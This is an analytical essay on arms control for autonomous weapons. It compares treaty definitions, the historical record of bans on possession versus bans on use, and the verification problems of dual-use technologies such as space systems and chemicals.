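People who call a limit "clear" may mean that it stands out, is precisely defined, or captures what they fear. A limit can have one of these qualities without the others. "No killer robots" stands out, but nobody can say exactly what a killer robot is. The 1899 Hague ban on projectiles filled with gas was fairly precise, but it did not cover gas released from canisters, which Germany used in the First World War. "Weapons beyond human control" describes the fear well, but an officer cannot use it to tell whether a particular weapon qualifies.

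### The fine print on cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) gets both a simple rule and a precise one by putting them in different articles. A cluster munition is a container that scatters small bombs, many of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. In Article 1, members promise never under any circumstances to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer these weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article 2 then defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms, and it leaves out the following:

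| What Article 2 excludes | What members may therefore keep |
|---|---|
| Munitions that dispense flares, smoke, pyrotechnics or chaff | Smoke screens, illumination, and decoys against radar and heat-seeking missiles |
| Munitions designed exclusively for air defence | Missiles that scatter explosives in the path of an aircraft |
| Munitions designed to produce electrical or electronic effects | Bombs that short-circuit power lines with conductive fibres |
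| Munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each weighs more than 4 kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation | Artillery shells that release a few sensor-guided charges against vehicles |

The 20-kilogram ceiling also lets members keep munitions that release heavier bombs. The convention excludes mines as well.

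Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters deliberately put the exceptions that states insisted on into the definition, where few people would look, because a complete prohibition stigmatises a weapon. The public can remember the prohibition in Article 1, while procurement officers work from the definition in Article 2. No state would arrive at the figure of 4 kilograms by guessing what a rival had in mind, but none has to, because the members negotiated the number and wrote it down.

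The last exclusion in the table covers artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, which each release two submunitions that search the ground for a vehicle as they fall and fire at it. The treaty exempts these shells partly because the submunitions find their own targets. In 2008 diplomats were worried about bomblets that hit whatever lay beneath them, so a sensor that picked out a tank looked like a humanitarian improvement. A treaty on autonomous weapons might treat this ability to find targets as the problem.

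The United States, Russia and China never joined the convention, so it is better evidence that states can draft this kind of text than that the text restrains armies that strongly want the weapon.

### Why "no AI" draws no line

Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Such a pledge would have raised endless questions about whether, for example, an army could move troops on civilian railways or a sewing machine factory could make rifles. States did manage to define submarines, aircraft and exploding bullets, and limits on the first two failed for reasons other than their definitions. Specific weapons that use a general-purpose technology can therefore be easy to define, even though the technology as a whole has no clear boundary.

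A "no AI" rule would cover harmless maintenance software and miss some weapons. A ship's gun from 1980 runs on rules engineers wrote by hand, which few people would now call AI, yet it can pick a target and fire. Instead of defining AI, diplomats have mostly tried to define a function, selecting and attacking targets without a human.

### Four texts

In a submission to the UN, the United States says its military defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once activated, including systems that an operator supervises and can override. The Defense Department uses this definition in its internal policy, Directive 3000.09, to decide which weapons need extra review by senior officials, but the policy does not ban them.

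China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It lists five features of an unacceptable weapon: it carries enough force to kill, completes its whole task without human intervention or control, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper does not present the list as complete, but the natural reading is that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. A system that people can suspend at any time may be acceptable, however autonomous it is.

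In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for two additions to whatever the Geneva talks produce. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or that have a target profile representing people. This wording closely follows the landmine ban. The second would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. That would exclude a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying commuters again by the time the weapon strikes.

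The fourth text comes from the Geneva expert group itself, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari analyses the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Paragraph 25 covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target and cause loss of life, with no human operator intervening. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded two understandings before the report's adoption. The first is that whether a system fits the description depends on its capability rather than the purpose it was designed for. The second is that a system still fits if people give it only a class of targets to choose from, but not if they have determined a specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation.

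### The hard cases

The texts lead to different results when applied to the same four systems. Some of the entries below are interpretations, because none of the texts names these systems.

| | US definition | China's unacceptable systems | ICRC's two rules | Expert group's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship defence gun firing by itself at incoming missiles | Inside | Outside | Allowed | Probably inside |
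| Loitering munition that searches an area for any tank | Inside | Outside | Allowed; banned if it searches for people | Inside |
| Drone that loses its link after an operator has picked the target | Outside | Outside | Not affected | Outside |
| Software that recommends targets to a hurried operator | Outside | Outside | Not affected | Outside |

Since 1980, navies have carried guns such as the American Phalanx, which can find and shoot at incoming missiles without further orders. European Security & Defence's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2024) describes autonomy in missile interception as accepted. A ban on everything inside the US definition would outlaw these guns. The expert group's description probably covers them too. Shooting down a missile need not kill anyone, but a gun that can also shoot down a crewed aircraft has the capability the chair called decisive. The ICRC's rules would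 allow the gun to fire at missiles. They would cause problems if attackers packed explosives into a fishing boat, because the boat is a military target only through its use.

Loitering munitions circle over an area before they attack, and the US military's classification of one can change with how its crew uses it. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement at the Geneva talks, gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank he has identified, but autonomous if he sends it to loiter and find a tank itself. The expert group's description starts from what a weapon can do, but its exception for targets that people have determined depends on how the weapon is used. For a missile that can be used in both ways, that description is hard to reconcile with the chair's statement about capability.

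The transcript United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a long argument between states over that exception. Ireland called it a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target goes out of date as the weapon travels further and flies for longer. Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets" instead of "a specific group of targets", so that a human would have to determine each target, not just the group. The chair's example of a formation answers part of this worry. The text may be precise enough for lawyers, but it is far less salient than "no gas", and it is hard to imagine two armies at war independently settling on that word order.

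Whether a definition uses "or" or "and" can determine whether it covers a drone that loses its radio link to jamming and relies on software to stay on the target its operator chose. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes a November 2024 draft that covered systems able to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. A drone that recognises its target again after the jamming starts arguably fits those words, since it identifies and engages the target without the operator. By December 2025 the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) required a system to identify, select *and* engage, so this drone would not be covered, because the operator selected the target. If the drone lost that target and picked another, it would have selected a target itself and would be covered. The 2012 version of the US directive required designers to prevent such a switch in semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned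 platforms.

China's definition covers only weapons that can't be stopped and that kill regardless of target. It is the only definition that would ban no weapon known to exist, so every signatory could keep its current weapons. An army would have little use for a weapon like this, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ban could still matter if it prevented someone from building such a weapon later.

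The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is the most recognisable line of the four. It would prohibit sentry guns from firing at people automatically and drones from hunting soldiers on their own, but still allow the systems that navies depend on. It addresses only part of the concern, because an autonomous weapon could still kill the crew of a tank. The expert group's July draft contained neither of the ICRC's rules. Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls on states to revisit the ban on anti-personnel systems.

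The expert group's broad description makes more sense for deciding which systems must meet duties such as testing than for deciding which to ban, but its breadth causes problems even then. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which Sari points out excluded a military weather station, since a missile battery can fire without its data. The later wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network where sensors and software change roles from one attack to the next, nobody may be able to say in advance which of them belong to the weapon or which need a legal review.

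### What counts as human control

Many governments prefer to require human control. This reflects what people fear better than any list of a weapon's components does, but it doesn't specify what the person must do. For example, a captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic decides when it may fire but doesn't approve each shot. With some drones, an operator approves the attack but may be unable to call it off afterward.

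The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets the level vary with the weapon. Turkey accepted the expert group's language on control on the understanding that it does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia also endorses human control but wants each state to choose the forms and methods, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments can all support such language while disagreeing about almost every practical case, so their support is weak evidence that they have found a common line.

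The definitions work worst when a human operator has to approve targets in a hurry. Software proposes a building or a person as a target, and an officer with a long queue has a few seconds to approve it. Formally, a human has selected the target. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the expert group's draft description would not cover such software, which Israel has reportedly used to inform targeting in Gaza. The same software might become part of an autonomous weapon if an army removed the officer and connected the software's output to a launcher. As long as the officer is there, none of the four texts covers it, even if he approves everything it suggests.

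A treaty could set a minimum time for each decision, but there is no obvious reason to choose two minutes over three, and an officer can spend that time looking only at the software's own summary. Requiring the officer to check evidence that the software did not supply would come closer to what people mean by judgement, but it would be much harder to write as a simple rule.

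## Limiting use or limiting possession

Once states have agreed which weapon to restrict, they must decide whether to ban possessing it or only using it. A limit on possession applies in peacetime, when lawyers and generals have time to read the details, but it is hard to find out what weapons a rival holds. Some weapons are visible to outsiders. The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspection clause, perhaps because, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest, the signatories assumed they could see each other's battleships under construction. When a state can build weapons in secret, verification usually requires access to its facilities. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention instead left states to take their suspicions to the UN Security Council, and the Soviet Union was building a new generation of biological weapons when it signed.

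A limit on use needs no inspectors if the victim can recognise a breach, as soldiers can in a gas attack. But armies have to keep obeying the limit during a war, when soldiers are frightened and angry and a junior officer may have to apply the rule at night. States also keep the weapon, so they can abandon the limit immediately. Three cases from the Second World War show how differently such limits can turn out.

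### Submarines and merchant ships

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another vessel was near. These rules had no time limit, and a protocol of November 1936 repeated them word for word so that other countries could join, as lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* explains. Germany joined that month, according to the UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*. Too few signatures was not the reason the rules failed, since by July 1938 the protocol had 11 signatories and 37 further members, a minister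 told the House of Commons (Hansard (1938)).

The First World War had already exposed the problem. A submarine depends on hiding, so a captain who surfaces to warn a ship loses his main advantage, and he has no room aboard for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed the older version of these rules at first. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, assured Parliament that the armed ships would not fight warships, but the government instructed merchant captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously chasing them, even if it had done nothing hostile yet. Germany accepted an American proposal to limit submarines to stopping and searching merchant ships, but Britain refused it. In January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare.

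In the Second World War, restraint in submarine warfare lasted only weeks. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered his navy to give warnings before attacking. Britain armed its merchant ships again, had them report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October that it had told them to ram submarines if they could. On 17 October Germany ordered its submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor, so the order was almost certainly not a response to Japanese submarine tactics.

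Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse to practicability, since submarines could not realistically follow the rules. That is nearly right, but a captain who couldn't put a merchant ship's crew somewhere safe could always let the ship go, as the Nuremberg tribunal pointed out when it found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol. The tribunal left these violations out of account in sentencing him, citing British and American conduct. The rules were impracticable only for a navy determined to cut off its enemy's supplies, and submarines were too good at that for any navy to hold them back for long. Military value therefore decided the result, and British countermeasures hastened it by making compliance riskier. Reciprocity did little to save the rules, because each side's precautions gave the other a reason to stop complying.

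### The bombing of cities in 1940

The rules on bombing were vaguer. A 1907 convention forbade attacks on undefended towns. Draft rules of 1923 allowed more bombing near the front than elsewhere, but states never adopted them. When war began in 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities as long as their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended. Poland could do little in return and made only one air attack on Germany.

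Germany and Britain treated each other more carefully. In *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, Wrage thinks that moral principle played some part in this, but that restraint also suited both governments. Britain did not want to lose American sympathy. Hitler, on one reading that Wrage cites, hoped the mere prospect of bombing would push Britain into a settlement.

Historians disagree about how this restraint ended. In Scharre and Lamberth's account, several German bombers lost their way on the night of 24 August 1940 and accidentally hit central London, Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, and an enraged Hitler launched the Blitz. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* gives the same sequence and maintains that neither air force had bombed indiscriminately before September. If that is right, better navigation might have prolonged the restraint.

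Other accounts date the break to May and treat it as deliberate. An essay on OUPblog points out that British bombers raided Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, three days before the German attack on Rotterdam that Scharre and Lamberth say changed British policy. The bombers then struck in or near German towns every night that conditions allowed. Times Higher Education's review of Richard Overy's *The Bombing War* reports his view that Britain dropped its limits because the situation on the Western Front was desperate. Grey quotes Overy making the same point, and *Airpower in 20th Century* also attributes the change to the military situation rather than Rotterdam. The OUPblog essay argues that Germany had already ordered the September raids on London to prepare for an invasion. Germany called the first big raid vengeance because people in western Germany, after weeks of nights in shelters,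 were demanding reprisals.

The May account fits the dates better, but the two accounts describe different thresholds. In May Britain accepted that attacks on military targets would kill civilians, whereas the dispute about August is over when cities became the target. There is no obvious way to separate the two. German orders that summer still told crews to hit military and industrial targets and avoid needless civilian deaths, and even the Blitz, which killed 43,000 people, was aimed largely at docks, factories and food stores, according to OUPblog. People on the ground could not tell what a crew had been aiming at, and crews often missed. A British report of August 1941, which Wrage quotes, found that only one in three of the aircraft that attacked their targets had come within five miles of them.

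The military value Britain expected from bombing probably determined when restraint ended, since it began bombing Germany in earnest when it was losing in France and had few other ways to hurt the enemy. It overestimated what the bombs would do. Because bombing was so inaccurate, it was then impractical to stop at any halfway point. Reciprocity helps explain why London was safer than Warsaw for a year, but it later drove the escalation.

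### Gas on the battlefield

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let states keep them. Many governments declared on joining that the ban would lapse if an enemy used gas first. By the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Germany used gas to murder people in the Holocaust, and Japan used small amounts in battle against China, which had no chemical weapons. Powers that could retaliate with gas did not use it against each other, apart from a few isolated and possibly unauthorised incidents in Poland.

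Scharre and Lamberth explain this by comparing the two world wars, both fought with a treaty against gas in force. In 1915 nobody knew what gas could do, every army was desperate to break the stalemate, and Germany feared that France would get there first. Artillery fired 66 million gas shells during the war, but gas caused less than one percent of its deaths. By 1940 everyone knew gas would not win battles. British planners preparing for a German invasion thought explosives would work better on the beaches, and planned to save gas for captured ports, where dockworkers would be unprotected. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty helped by setting an obvious limit, but they don't think it was decisive.

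Low military value can't fully explain why countries held back gas, because Japan evidently found it worth using against an enemy that had none. Reciprocity therefore looks like the deciding factor. Japan's case is imperfect evidence for this, since an army without gas probably also had fewer masks, which would make gas more effective against it. But Britain's plans for the ports also support this explanation, because Britain saw a use for gas and still held it back.

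The rule was also easy to obey. Leaders could keep gas locked in depots under central control, whereas submarines and bombers were in regular use under officers who had to judge each target themselves. The stockpiles that the protocol allowed were also the means of enforcing it, because governments could threaten to retaliate with them. Without inspectors, a ban on possession in 1925 might have disarmed the governments that complied and left them unable to make that threat against the others.

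### Whether complete bans last longer

Gas was subject to a complete ban on use, while the rules for submarines and bombers depended on circumstances, so all three cases fit the pattern that Scharre and Lamberth found. Sorting more of their cases by whether the rule covers possession or use makes that finding easier to test:

| | Complete ban | Rule with limits or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Chemical weapons (1993): mostly held, with inspections. Biological weapons (1972): mostly held, but with a huge secret Soviet programme. | Battleship tonnage (1922): held for about 14 years. Strategic missile launchers (1972): held. |
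| Use | Gas (1925): held between powers able to retaliate, broken elsewhere. Expanding bullets (1899): mostly held. Bombs dropped from balloons (1907): broken within weeks of war in 1914. | Submarines (1930 and 1936): collapsed within weeks. Bombing only military targets: collapsed in 1940. Mines (1980): widely ignored. |

Conditional rules on use have the worst record in the table, but states may have chosen them for the weapons they most wanted to keep. Russia proposed a complete ban on submarines in 1899, as did Britain in 1921, and other governments refused both times. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have worked, but the countries that rejected it would presumably have had the same reasons to break it.

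Mines make a fairer test because the weapon stayed roughly the same while the rule changed. The 1980 rules let armies lay mines near towns if the minefields were marked or close to an enemy military objective. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, many of them unmarked. The complete ban of 1997 worked better among its members, although these were the states most willing to do without mines, and some have since left. Complete bans also fail when armies badly want the weapon, as the medieval crossbow ban did despite its simplicity.

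The complicated peacetime treaties in the upper right of the table remain the exception. The Washington treaty limited the tonnage of five navies and the size and number of guns on each ship, but nobody had to apply those limits in combat. The treaty ended because Japan resented its share, not because anyone misunderstood the rules.

### Regulating behaviour instead

The most natural way to limit military AI is to regulate its use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that military AI will look like civilian AI from the outside and that states will refuse the inspections needed to tell them apart. For such technologies, it recommends managing behaviour rather than limiting capabilities, but it accepts that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

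How much that matters depends on how much damage a single violation would do. As in the earlier game, a state needs far more confidence in its rival if being cheated once would be a disaster. Behavioural rules therefore suit harms that a state can absorb once. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of rules for how uncrewed warships should act near other ships. Each navy could write its own software, everyone nearby could see whether a ship kept its distance, and the first breach would be more likely to cause a near miss than to lose a war. Such a rule would also operate mostly in peacetime, so it would largely avoid the test of war, which the submarine rules failed.

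A rule that a human must choose each target is much harder to keep. If states limited possession, armies could own supervised drones but not autonomous ones. The two can be the same aircraft with different software, and Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could update a whole fleet after the inspectors had gone, far faster than it could build missiles. A government also could not lock the forbidden weapon in a depot, as it could with gas, because troops at the front would already have the permitted version.

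Suppose instead that the limit applied to use. A wrecked drone beside a burnt-out truck shows that somebody attacked the truck, but not whether an operator chose it. The attacker may have records, but it can edit them or decline to share them. To see what this does to restraint, let q be the chance that a violation in any round is recognised as one, after which both sides arm forever. Holding back then pays if

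δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)]

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5 if the victim detects every violation and 0.8 if the victim detects only one in four. The victim may also see violations that never happened, as Londoners could have in August 1940.

Wartime pressure would make a rule requiring human approval of each target even harder to keep. The operator usually needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A side that obeyed the rule could then lose its weapons or its targets, as submarines could when they obeyed the duty to surface near armed merchant ships. A government could still comply by letting the target go, but submarine captains had the same option and the duty to surface still broke down.

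States could regulate what others can observe, rather than whether a human or a machine chose the target. They might forbid all strikes on certain objects or in certain areas, though much of that would repeat existing law. Or they could limit possession of something visible. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones hunting people could prohibit all armed small drones, autonomous or not. Outsiders could check compliance with a ban on these drones more easily than with limits on software, but armies that now depend on piloted drones would have to give those up as well.

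## Technology with civilian uses and bans defined by purpose

Inspectors checking compliance with a ban on armed small drones would find many drones owned by builders, farmers and police forces, and some of these drones need only small changes to carry munitions. Most technologies that armies use also have civilian uses. States have managed to limit some of these technologies and failed to limit others, and Vaynman and Volpe try to explain the difference by two properties of the technology.

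### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on whether the two differ in appearance, development or deployment, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's range of uses and unit cost.

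When distinguishability is low, states have to look more closely to catch a cheat. When integration is high, inspectors who look closely learn about much else besides. Someone who inspects a nuclear power plant finds out little about the country's tanks. Someone who searches a drone factory for armed drones also sees how the country makes its other drones, which buildings an enemy should bomb, and perhaps a commercial battery design worth stealing. The two properties combine in four ways:

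| | Military and civilian versions look different | Military and civilian versions look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Little to check and little to expose, so the best prospects. Example: long-range missiles after 1970. | States need inspectors but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology. |
| Many uses | Inspectors would learn too much, but states can often do without them or restrict them. Example: tanks and combat aircraft. | The "dead zone": states need inspectors and will not let them in. Example: spacecraft after 1970. |

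Long-range missiles are a useful test because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme was using the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the Cuban missile crisis and the growing equality of the two arsenals made a deal more attractive. They doubt that better spy satellites explain the change, since a 1971 intelligence estimate attributed it to the rockets and their launch sites, although the United States still needed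 photographs of the silos.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but the only secrets they mentioned were nuclear. They also saw that inspections would reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

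Tanks are easy to distinguish from civilian vehicles, but armies use tanks and combat aircraft so widely that inspecting them closely reveals a lot about the army. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go, and the Korean armistice confined inspectors to designated ports of entry.

The dead zone depends on what inspections states will accept as well as on what inspectors could find. Germany could not refuse inspections after losing the First World War, so Allied inspectors searched its factories, many of which could make both military and civilian goods. Even so, Vaynman and Volpe report that one firm produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

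### The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved in the opposite direction from missiles. In the 1960s an observer could usually tell what a satellite was for. Spy satellites, for example, often flew over the poles so that the Earth's rotation would bring new territory into view. An American analyst found in 1969 that anyone who knew the signs could identify most Soviet spacecraft from public information. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. American officials had considered inspecting launches, but worried that the Soviets would then ask to inspect launches of American spy satellites. They also saw little reason for either side to cheat, since missiles were a cheaper and better way to deliver a warhead.

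In the 1970s, crews began to dock with space stations. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also get close enough to destroy it. The Soviets feared that the American Space Shuttle might attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, and the CIA expected the Mir space station to give the Soviet military cover for anti-satellite research. Both governments also had more to keep secret, because armed forces and companies were coming to depend on satellites for navigation, communication and many other purposes.

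President Carter wanted a ban that the United States could verify. In August 1977, his officials agreed that this would be extremely difficult because so many spacecraft built for other purposes could serve as weapons. Talks opened in Helsinki in June 1978 and continued in Bern and Vienna in 1979. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans refused, saying they would never use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that.

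Vaynman and Volpe argue that this dispute had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but that may be too strong. On 17 May 1979, the American secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that the Vienna round was making progress and that the delegations had started on a joint draft, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*. He may have been exaggerating the progress out of diplomacy, and the Americans were still discussing the Shuttle problem internally at the end of that month. But a joint draft suggests that the talks had not completely stalled when relations collapsed.

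The two sides also stood to lose different things from a ban. As the talks opened, NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* reported that the Soviet Union had twice blown up its own target satellites, by American experts' count, and that the United States was thought to be behind. A ban on testing and building would have preserved that lead, or erased it if the Soviets had to scrap their weapons.

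In August 1981 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty against all weapons in space. Stearman (1981), in *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memorandum for the White House, agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's first flight had probably prompted the offer, and added that the Soviets tended to seek arms control when they saw the Americans pulling ahead. The Reagan administration rejected Soviet proposals because of verification. It told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban when some spacecraft were inherently capable of attack, and that letting the Soviets inspect American spacecraft could expose secrets and harm civilian uses of space. A last round of talks, from 1987 to 1989, ended the same way.

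Verification is a convenient reason to give for refusing an unwanted treaty, and the Reagan administration had other reasons to refuse. It was developing missile defences in space and successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985. Two facts still support Vaynman and Volpe's argument. Carter's officials, who did want a ban, raised the same difficulty with verification in private. And in 1987, while the space talks were making no progress, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted highly intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles. Bad relations alone can't explain why they could inspect missiles but not satellites, although a difference in how much each side wanted the weapons might.

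### How strong the evidence is

The data set covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some changed over time, so there are 29 episodes. By their own scoring, Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, neutral results in five, and evidence against it in none.

Part of the reason is that the predictions for the middle two cells are loose. Vaynman and Volpe expect "modest" prospects there, which is consistent with both success and failure. The missile freeze of 1964 failed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded, yet both count as strong support for the same hypothesis. The theory differs from a general pessimism about inspections mostly in its prediction for the dead zone, and only five episodes fall there: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space since 1970, biotechnology since 1953, and motor vehicles.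 The last two do little to support the prediction, which leaves three. States did sign a treaty on biological weapons. The table records no agreements on motor vehicles and counts this as strong support, but it is hard to see why states would have wanted to give up lorries in the first place.

The scores also depend heavily on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe rate each property as high or low from case histories, and when the evidence conflicts they decide which part matters most. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical ratings. Both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are rare in armed forces but widespread in the economy. Yet they put chemicals in the cell where inspections are possible and biotechnology in the dead zone. They attribute the difference to the fact that by the 1990s chemical companies had few secrets left and were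 used to government inspectors, while biotechnology companies had new discoveries to protect. This is sensible, but they found it by studying how each industry reacted to proposed inspections. Nobody could have predicted from the ratings alone which treaty would get inspectors.

The classification of the Biological Weapons Convention also depends on when biotechnology is considered widespread. Vaynman and Volpe use 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but by their own account the technology's uses multiplied only after 1973, when researchers learned to recombine DNA. States negotiated the convention before then. If 1973 is the better date, the convention belongs in the cell where Vaynman and Volpe expect states to accept inspections or settle for a narrow limit, but the states that negotiated it did neither.

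### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Under this theory, AI falls in the dead zone, so Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". To verify compliance, a rival would need access to software whose methods are also used in other weapons and commercial products.

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, however, because the data set leaves out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and semiconductors. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of these would fall in the dead zone, but that including them would overstate the support for their theory, because states gain little from mutual restraint on them and so have never seriously tried. Likewise, if states never sign a treaty on all military AI, that will be weak evidence that inspection problems were the cause.

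For technologies with many uses, the data set usually rates the weapon and not the technology behind it. Armies also use lasers for sensing and communication, but the data set covers them only as weapons, which it rates as easy to distinguish. If we treat AI the same way, the results vary. Software that recommends targets probably belongs in the dead zone, because it resembles commercial software for sorting images and records, and an inspector who understood it would learn how the army finds its enemies. Small drones that hunt for targets belong there too. A large uncrewed warship with missile launchers does not, since foreign governments could count such ships much as they counted battleships in the 1920s.

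Other uses fit the four cells badly. No government would let a rival examine its nuclear command system to check for software that could launch weapons without a human order. Yet such software should fall in the most promising cell, because it would have one use and no civilian counterpart. The mismatch arises because integration measures how many other things an inspection exposes, not whether the inspected item is itself too secret to show.

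Distinguishability has a similar gap, because it measures how easily outsiders can tell a military system from a civilian one, and many proposed limits on AI would permit some military systems and forbid others. An armed drone is a weapon whether or not it waits for an operator to choose the target. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI is therefore well founded for limits on software, including some that their definition doesn't cover, but much less so for limits on machines that outsiders can see and count.

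### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans developing, making, holding and using chemical weapons, and provides for inspections. Yet chemicals seem almost as difficult to bring under arms control as software. The nerve agent sarin and the common industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless liquids. The chemical industry makes more than 70,000 substances, often in plants that can switch from one to another.

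The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids having to list every dangerous chemical by using what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, or law enforcement. Because the ban is the default and permitted uses are exceptions, it also covers toxic chemicals that have not yet been invented.

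Because people can easily lie about their intentions, the article allows the exception only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". If a laboratory claims to test gas masks, a few grams of sarin would fit that purpose, but several tonnes would not. A factory that claims to make pesticide would fail the condition on type if it held any amount of an agent with no use in farming. Inspectors can therefore compare the chemicals on site with the owner's stated purpose, without having to know the owner's intentions.

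Under a different rule, munitions count as weapons if they were designed specifically to release toxic chemicals, and equipment counts if it was designed specifically for use with such munitions. An artillery shell built to spread nerve agent has no legitimate use, so its design is sufficient evidence of its purpose.

Inspectors can't visit every plant equally often, so the convention sorts certain chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

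| Schedule | What it lists | Example | Quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents and close precursors with little peaceful use | Sarin, sulphur mustard, ricin | A state may hold no more than one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| 2 | Chemicals with legitimate uses that someone could divert to make weapons | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | States declare plants above thresholds that vary with the chemical |
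| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | States declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year; those above 200 tonnes are open to inspection |

The schedules guide inspections, but they don't define the ban. Chlorine isn't on any of them, although Vaynman and Volpe put it on the third. Water companies buy it freely, and it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody fills a bomb with it. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and its air force later dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. The purpose criterion made these attacks illegal but didn't prevent them.

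Members also had to declare and destroy any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. A member that suspects another can ask for an inspection of any site. Western governments had insisted on mandatory inspections from the start of negotiations in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. The worry about secrets then eased because the host of an inspection may "manage access" by covering equipment or locking papers in a safe, and because chemical companies, which already dealt with safety inspectors at home, helped to write the procedures.

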